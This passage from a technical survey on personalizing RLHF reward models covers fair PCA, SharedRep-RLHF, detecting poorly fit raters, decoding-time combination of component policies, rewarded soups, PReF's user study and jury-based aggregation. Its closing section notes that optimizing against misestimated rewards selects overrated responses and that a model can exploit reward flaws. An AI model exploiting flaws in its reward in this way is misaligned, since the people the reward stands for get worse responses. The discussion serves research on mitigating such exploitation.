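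In the example, each group's own best error is zero because one component describes it fully. The three losses add up to 1 for any two-dimensional space, so the largest is at least 1/3. The space perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) achieves this minimum, with a loss of 1/3 for each group. The results below assume, as before, that features are independent and normally distributed.

| Two components chosen by | Pairs ranked correctly, 95 majority raters | Pairs ranked correctly, five humour raters | Average |
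|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 100% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Largest group loss | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The five gain 30 points, but the other 95 lose 20 each. Few developers would accept that exchange when a third component removes the conflict. Samadi and colleagues prove a similar general result for two groups. Their polynomial-time algorithm needs at most one component more than the developer asked for, and it guarantees that neither group's loss exceeds what the best fair solution with the original number would give.

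Fair principal component analysis uses observed data, but a developer has to estimate raters' reward directions from their choices. If a small group has made only a few comparisons, much of the group's apparent loss may be noise, and the method would then fit the shared components to that noise.

### A personal remainder

Another option is to add a penalized personal term to each rater's direction, so that the direction can lie outside the space the components span. With unlimited data, Nina's term would recover her taste for humour.

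With realistic data it would recover almost nothing. Suppose her remainder has a squared length of 0.36 and could point in any direction of a 4,096-number embedding. The shrinkage formula used earlier for new raters then gives

share recovered ≈ 1 / (1 + 4 × 4,096 / (0.36n))

after n comparisons, even if every choice is close to even. That is 0.5% after 225 comparisons, the median in the Community Alignment sample. Recovering half would take about 45,000. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which would lower the number, but a free personal direction is still only realistic for people who answer a great many questions.

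*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on simulated users with that much data. In its version of PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stood in for the users, one of whom agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A separate model preserved this user's preferences, but a single shared reward did not. A model that shares one network and learns a code for each user had the best average accuracy of all the methods, but it only partly preserved this user's preferences. Choosing a method by average accuracy would therefore have served this user less well than using a separate model.

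Fine-tuning a separate reward model for each simulated user also lowered scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

However, a user who usually opposes the majority isn't necessarily hard to model with shared components. Reversing the majority's choice would correctly predict this user's choice 67% of the time, and a negative weight can produce that reversal. Reversal wouldn't help with the humour raters, who agree with the majority about half the time.

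### SharedRep-RLHF

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (September 2025) tested whether shared components help when a minority group supplies little data. They compared their method, *SharedRep-RLHF*, with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group and then trains a language model to do well for the group with the lowest reward. SharedRep-RLHF has the same aim, but the groups share K linear components, and each group has its own non-negative weights that sum to 1.

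Formulas generate all the preferences, and the developer knows which group made each comparison. In a task about continuing film reviews, the majority wants short text. The minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In a mathematics task, both groups give correct answers a weight of 20%. The majority gives the rest to brevity, and the minority gives it to step-by-step explanation. The table gives average scores for the trained language models' responses.

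| Task | Minority share of data | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Film reviews | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
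| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

Training on the true rewards gave the minority 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing components closed part of the gap to these scores when the minority was small, and the majority gained as well. But on mathematics, MaxMin gave the minority higher scores than sharing did when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. Its minority score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

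In a third task, which used chatbot answers, the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority cared mostly about harmlessness. When the minority made up 1% of raters, its score rose from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

These experiments test learning from scarce data, with enough components to represent every group's preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues used two components for film reviews and chatbot answers and 16 for mathematics, and two are enough to represent any two groups' linear reward functions exactly. On the same frozen embedding, the best possible fit would therefore match that of two separate models, so the gains probably come from how training proceeds. The minority also had something in common with the majority in every task. A group with nothing in common with anyone else, like the five humour raters, would have less to gain.

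The error bound in the accompanying theory is too strong. For every group, it depends on the total number of comparisons, whoever made them, so it would cover even a group that had made a single comparison, which can't be enough to determine its weights. The proof bounds an average over all groups' comparisons and then applies that bound to each group separately.

### Finding the missed raters

A developer who can't serve a rater well may still be able to detect that the components miss that rater's preferences. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) studies robots that infer what a person wants from demonstrations or from a push on the robot's arm. Tracking uncertainty over the available objectives shows which of them is most likely to be right, but not whether any of them is. The robot therefore also estimates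 how well its objectives can explain the person's input, and this "situational confidence" determines how it uses the input.

For a reward model, the equivalent is a rater's held-out accuracy under her best weights. Low accuracy can also mean that she answers carelessly or sees mostly close pairs, so the developer needs to repeat some questions. If she gives the same answer 82% of the time, she picks her favoured side about 90% of the time, by the formula in the first section. A model that predicts only half of her choices is then missing something she cares about.

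Identifying the raters whose preferences the components miss takes more data than most people provide. In the PRISM split that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median rater had 15 held-out comparisons, so one person's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points. If the population reward's 63.3% accuracy held equally for everyone, about 150 of the 1,029 raters would still score below 50% by chance. A rater would need nearly 60 held-out comparisons for a score of 50% to be two standard errors below the average.

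A developer can still test for missed raters, without identifying them, by checking whether accuracy varies across raters more than chance would explain. The developer can also pool raters into groups. With fifty raters and 15 comparisons each, the standard error of a group's accuracy falls to about two percentage points, provided the developer didn't choose the group because the components fit it poorly.

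### Should strong disagreement count for less?

All these remedies assume that unusual choices express real tastes. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, argue for more caution. They train reward models for seven countries in PRISM, starting from a "global" reward model. When a rater's choice contradicts the global model only slightly, they treat it as a subtle cultural difference. When it contradicts the model strongly, they consider it more likely to be an error or an extreme view. Each comparison gets the weight

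min(exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), 1),

where both scores come from the global model. With β = 1, a choice that the global model puts 1 point behind counts for 0.37 of a normal comparison, and one 3 points behind counts for 0.05. A second step, which is optional, drops the comparisons on which rater and global model agree.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven countries, with each of two global models as the starting point. The middle column includes only comparisons where the rater disagreed with the global model.

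| Training on each country's data | OpenAssistant, all comparisons | OpenAssistant, contradicting comparisons | Tülu 3, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0%, by definition | 62.6% |
| All comparisons equal | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Strong disagreement discounted | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Discounted, and agreeing comparisons dropped | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Strong disagreement emphasized | 56.6% | 46.7% | 61.8% |

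Discounting alone lowered overall accuracy by a point with one model and made almost no difference with the other. Discounting combined with dropping the agreeing comparisons raised accuracy slightly with OpenAssistant and lowered it with Tülu 3. The effect also varied by country. With OpenAssistant, the combination raised accuracy for Mexico from 60.9% to 67.7% but lowered it for Australia from 59.9% to 59.2%.

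The last row is the best evidence for the cautious view, since emphasizing strong disagreement made predictions worse overall with both models. But predictions would also get worse if the disagreements were real but uncommon, because most test comparisons don't involve them. A high score in the middle column may mean that the model has become skewed, so Oh and colleagues don't treat it as a success. They also warn that a preference isn't authentically cultural just because it contradicts a global model, and that countries contain minorities of their own.

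The formula's main weakness is that it considers each comparison separately. Suppose 95% of raters share the usual taste and pick the unpopular response in 7% of strongly one-sided pairs, while the other 5% have the opposite taste and pick it in 93%. If a rater picks the unpopular response once, the chance that they have the opposite taste is 41%, so some doubt about the choice is reasonable. If they do so three times in a row, the chance is 99%, and discounting each choice would throw away nearly conclusive evidence. A model that records who made each comparison can discount isolated surprises and keep repeated ones, and a penalty on personal weights already does roughly this.

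### Measurements on real raters

There is little direct evidence about raters whose preferences the components miss. Dong and colleagues looked for minority users among the five most active raters of the Reddit summaries. At least one rater disagreed with the others on 49% of items, but each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so none was a consistent outsider. Five raters are too few to say much, because even if one rater in 20 had an unusual taste, a random group of five would include nobody like that 77% of the time.

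RBD's null results on PRISM and Community Alignment don't show whether the components miss some raters' preferences. A rater whose preferences lie outside the components gains nothing from weights on them, so the results would be the same whether the model missed nobody or many people.

Measuring what the components miss requires raters who have each answered enough questions to fit a separate reward function. The 40 Reddit workers in the LoRe experiments, with about 4,000 comparisons each, come closest. A developer could fit a model to each worker separately and check whether it predicts their choices clearly better than the shared one. But a taste held by one person in 20 would appear in only about two of the 40 workers, and the check would still miss any taste that the embedding doesn't record.

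## How are fitted personal rewards used to choose responses?

In the earlier sections, the test of a fitted reward was how well it predicted a rater's choices between two existing responses. To serve a rater, a system has to use the reward to choose the response she gets. It can rank several finished responses, steer a language model as it generates one, or combine models trained on separate components.

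### Ranking sampled responses

The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward w · φ(x, y). Of the earlier responses A, B and C, Ruth would get A, while Sam and Tom would get C. The component scores are the same for everyone, so the system computes them once per response and then needs only K multiplications to score it for another rater. Developers can use this method with a language model they can't retrain.

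The method can only find a good response if the pool contains one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tested this by picking, from up to 64 responses, the one whose wording was closest to text the user had actually written. The match kept improving as the pool grew to 64, so the pools contained responses that suited the user better than a typical single sample. But large pools take a lot of compute, and scoring one with an eight-billion-parameter reward model took about as much as generating it.

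### One model per component

A language model's policy π gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). RLHF usually looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π departs from it, and β is the strength of the penalty for doing so. The best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

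where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check this by solving for r and substituting it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π\*.

Training a policy for every rater would be too expensive. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, instead train one policy πₖ for each component, which ideally is proportional to π₀ exp(φₖ/β). Raising each policy to the power of the rater's weight and multiplying gives

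∏ₖ πₖ^(wₖ) ∝ π₀^(Σₖ wₖ) exp(Σₖ wₖφₖ/β).

Because the simplex weights sum to one, the weighted geometric mean of the component policies is proportional to π₀ exp(rᵢ/β). Normalizing it gives rater i's best policy, so K trained models can serve any number of raters.

For example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, β = 1, and a rater has weights of 0.5 on detail and 0.5 on warmth.

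| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on detail | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Trained on warmth | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Geometric mean, normalized | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| One of the two models, picked at random | 37% | 18% | 46% |

The third row is exactly what training on her own rewards of 1.25, 1 and 1.5 would give. Picking a model at random gives the compromise response B less often, because neither model favours it.

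When the weights don't sum to one, we have to multiply by π₀ raised to the power 1 − Σₖ wₖ. Tom's weights of −1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth then give π₀^1.5 × π_warmth^0.5 / π_detail. Dividing by a model's probabilities is risky where they are small and inaccurate, but Shi and colleagues had some success with negative weights that summed to one. As they moved the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, as intended.

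Bose and colleagues propose combining models in this way for LoRe, but they evaluated its predictions rather than generated text. They point out that the people in existing datasets aren't available to judge new responses. Unlike named components such as helpfulness, learned components could be replaced with mixtures that give the same rewards, and a developer would then train different component models. The combined result would be the same with exact policies and the correction for π₀, but it might differ with imperfectly trained models.

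### From whole responses to single tokens

The geometric mean is exact for the probabilities of whole responses, but language models write one token at a time, and normalizing over all possible responses is impossible in practice. Shi and colleagues therefore combine the models' probabilities for each next token and choose the token with the highest combined probability.

This can go wrong when the models give a token similar probabilities but differ on what follows it. Suppose two equally weighted models each start a response with "Yes" or "Well" half the time. After "Yes", they finish the same way. After "Well", there are two possible endings, and each model gives a different one 99% probability. No response starting with "Well" is likely under both models, so the geometric mean over whole responses gives "Well" a probability of only 17%. Combining token by token gives it 50%, because the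 models differ only on later tokens.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with real text. They combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find physicists who were also authors. For 200 completions, they compared the combined probabilities with those from a prompt that asked for both at once. The correlation was 0.958 when they multiplied whole-string probabilities, but only 0.090 when they combined probabilities token by token. The token-level method gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

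The algorithm writes many partial responses in parallel. It gives each one a weight that corrects for the difference between the token-level and whole-response probabilities, and regularly replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. The result approaches the exact distribution as the number of partial responses grows, but more partial responses also require more computation.

### Steering with predicted scores

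A system can also steer the reference model without training a model for each component. The exact rule multiplies the reference model's probability for each next token by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the model might finish the response after that token. Since nobody can compute this average, steering methods estimate how good the finished response will be.

Because a rater's reward is a weighted sum of component scores, the expected reward of an unfinished response is the same weighted sum of its expected component scores. One network that predicts these K expected scores from unfinished text can therefore guide generation for every rater. This is an approximation, because it uses the exponential of the average reward instead of the average of the exponential, but the difference is small if rewards vary little compared with β.

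Shenfeld and colleagues used one such method, value augmented sampling, with PReF on simulated PRISM participants. After ten answers from each participant, a language model acting as that participant preferred the steered response to an unpersonalized one 80.2% of the time. Responses based on instructions the real participants had written for chatbots won 61.9% of the time. PReF's win rate was also around 10 points higher than with a single reward for everyone.

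*Rethinking Personalized Generation* steers only when the model is uncertain about the next token. It calculates which change to the model's internal state would raise the predicted score, then favours tokens in that direction. On two of three types of task, one steered response was about as good as the best of two to four samples. Steering takes much less computation than choosing from a pool of 64 responses, but it is also much less effective. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) says a major challenge for such methods is keeping the text fluent while raising its reward.

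### Averaging network parameters

Combining K models at each token means running all of them. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, run only one. They fine-tune copies of the same starting model on different rewards, then average the parameters using the rater's weights:

θᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖθₖ.

If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as taking a geometric mean of their token probabilities. A network's output depends nonlinearly on the parameters in deeper layers, so averaging those generally gives a different policy. Ramé and colleagues rely on the empirical finding that averages of networks fine-tuned from a common start often work well. They prove near-optimality only for quadratic rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, the best policy need not be one that averaging the networks can produce.

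In an experiment with three equally weighted objectives, combining token probabilities gave 12.8% more reward than averaging parameters. Combining probabilities did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. With weights of (5, −4), the averaged network repeated the word "Start". Existing reward models scored these responses, so the results show how well each method maximises the given rewards, not whether people prefer the responses.

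### PReF's study with people

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and could choose either response or neither. PReF selected the first 15 questions and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights. The last 15 compared a default GPT-4o response with a personalized one, and the volunteers didn't know that the purpose had changed.

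The components came from the simulated raters in the Attributes dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it revise its default response according to many random pairs of traits, such as formal and confident. They then ranked the revisions by estimated reward for each volunteer and picked the top one. The personalized responses had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

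The volunteers liked the whole procedure's output better than GPT-4o's default, but their individual weights may not be the reason, since every personalized response was a revision and the default wasn't. The volunteers might have liked most revisions better, or they might all have preferred the same few traits. To find out, the researchers could have included revisions chosen with another participant's weights, with the average weights, or at random.

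Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalized response, while others were close to indifferent. If the confidence interval reflects variation between volunteers, their win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, twice what chance would produce with 15 questions each. But this variation doesn't settle the matter either, because a response trait that suits most people and leaves the rest indifferent would produce the same pattern.

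The appendix also shows win rates for only 25 participants and doesn't explain why the other three are missing. All the responses were single paragraphs, so the study provides little evidence about longer answers. Nor does it provide much evidence about people unlike these volunteers.

### A jury of fitted raters

Some decisions need one response for a whole group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses fitted personal rewards as a simulated jury. A language model proposes several responses, each juror's reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with society's changing values without retraining the language model or the components, the developer collects comparisons from new people, fits their weights on the same components and adds these people to the jury.

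Jurors submit rankings, so doubling a juror's weights doesn't change their vote. Using rankings avoids having to decide whether large weights mean strong preferences or careful answers, but it also ignores how much each juror cares.

Freedman's proof of concept used six moral concerns as components: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She chose weights for simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each century had either a majority and a minority view or two equal camps. Weights fitted to the simulated people's comparisons ranked pairs of new responses in the same order as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time.

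Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so for only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the most frequent winner under plurality voting and instant runoff was the 16th-century jury's favourite, while under Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, it was the 20th-century jury's. A developer's choice of voting rule can therefore change which response a mixed jury selects.

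The experiment shows how the pipeline works, but it doesn't test whether a jury would represent real people, because the components were given and the simulated people followed the model exactly. Freedman also bounds the difference between the jury's values and the current population's, but only for values that the fixed components can express.

Freedman suggests, but doesn't test, that a diverse jury would be harder to exploit than a single reward model because flaws in one juror's reward would be outvoted. A diverse jury should help with errors in individual jurors' weights, but all the jurors use the same components. If one component mistakenly gives high scores to confident nonsense, every juror with a positive weight on it will make the same mistake.

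### Optimizing against wrong weights

Held-out accuracy measures errors on ordinary pairs of responses, but optimizing for the highest estimated reward tends to find responses that the model overrates.

For a policy with the KL penalty, we can calculate the cost of wrong weights. Let e be the error in a rater's weights and C the covariance matrix of the component scores across responses to a prompt. If the error is small, it reduces the penalized objective by about

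eᵀCe / (2β).

Halving β doubles this loss. Using the population average instead of personal weights gives a loss of about δᵀCδ/(2β), where δ is the difference between the rater's true weights and the average. Personal weights therefore help only if their errors cause a smaller loss than this. In the earlier example with eight components, unpenalized estimates had a variance of 3.2 after ten comparisons, while the true weights had a variance of only 0.25 across the population. By this approximation, using those estimates would give about 13 times the loss of using the average, while shrinking them towards the average would give about 7% less loss than using the average.

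With best-of-N sampling, the improvement in true reward depends on the correlation ρ between estimated and true rewards across the pool. If both are normally distributed, the chosen response is better than average by 1.0ρ standard deviations for a pool of four and 2.3ρ for a pool of 64. The estimated reward rises by 1.0 or 2.3 standard deviations, so at ρ = 0.5 the estimated improvement is twice the true one. If ρ is negative, a larger pool makes the choice worse. Nina, from the previous section, dislikes detail and likes humour, and the closest simplex mixture of detail and warmth has a correlation of about −0.09 with her true reward. The best of 64 responses by that mixture would be about 0.2 standard deviations worse for her than a random response.

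The closest experimental evidence comes from *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, in which four general-purpose reward models chose from pools of up to 64 responses. As the pools grew, the match between the chosen responses and the user's own writing mostly stayed flat or got worse, even though the models could read the user's profile. With 64 responses, the best model achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement. Ma and colleagues also found that no reward model, including Gemini 3 Flash, the best frontier model they tested, exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject area of their personalized benchmark. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) reports that a smaller β, which allows stronger steering, may make results worse.

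None of these experiments fitted weights to a few comparisons and then optimized against them with increasing strength, so they don't measure how much the errors in such weights matter. Cai and colleagues warn that limited personal feedback can make it easier for a model to exploit flaws in the reward, but they don't measure this effect either.

To allow for uncertainty about a rater's weights, one can score responses using her average weights, given her answers. Because the reward is linear in the weights, the response that scores highest also has the highest expected reward, provided the components and the population distribution are right. Shrinkage gives roughly these average weights, but it doesn't correct errors in the components, which is a reason to keep β high or the pool small. Cai and colleagues also suggest using a shared safety model to filter out harmful responses that a personal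 reward might favour.
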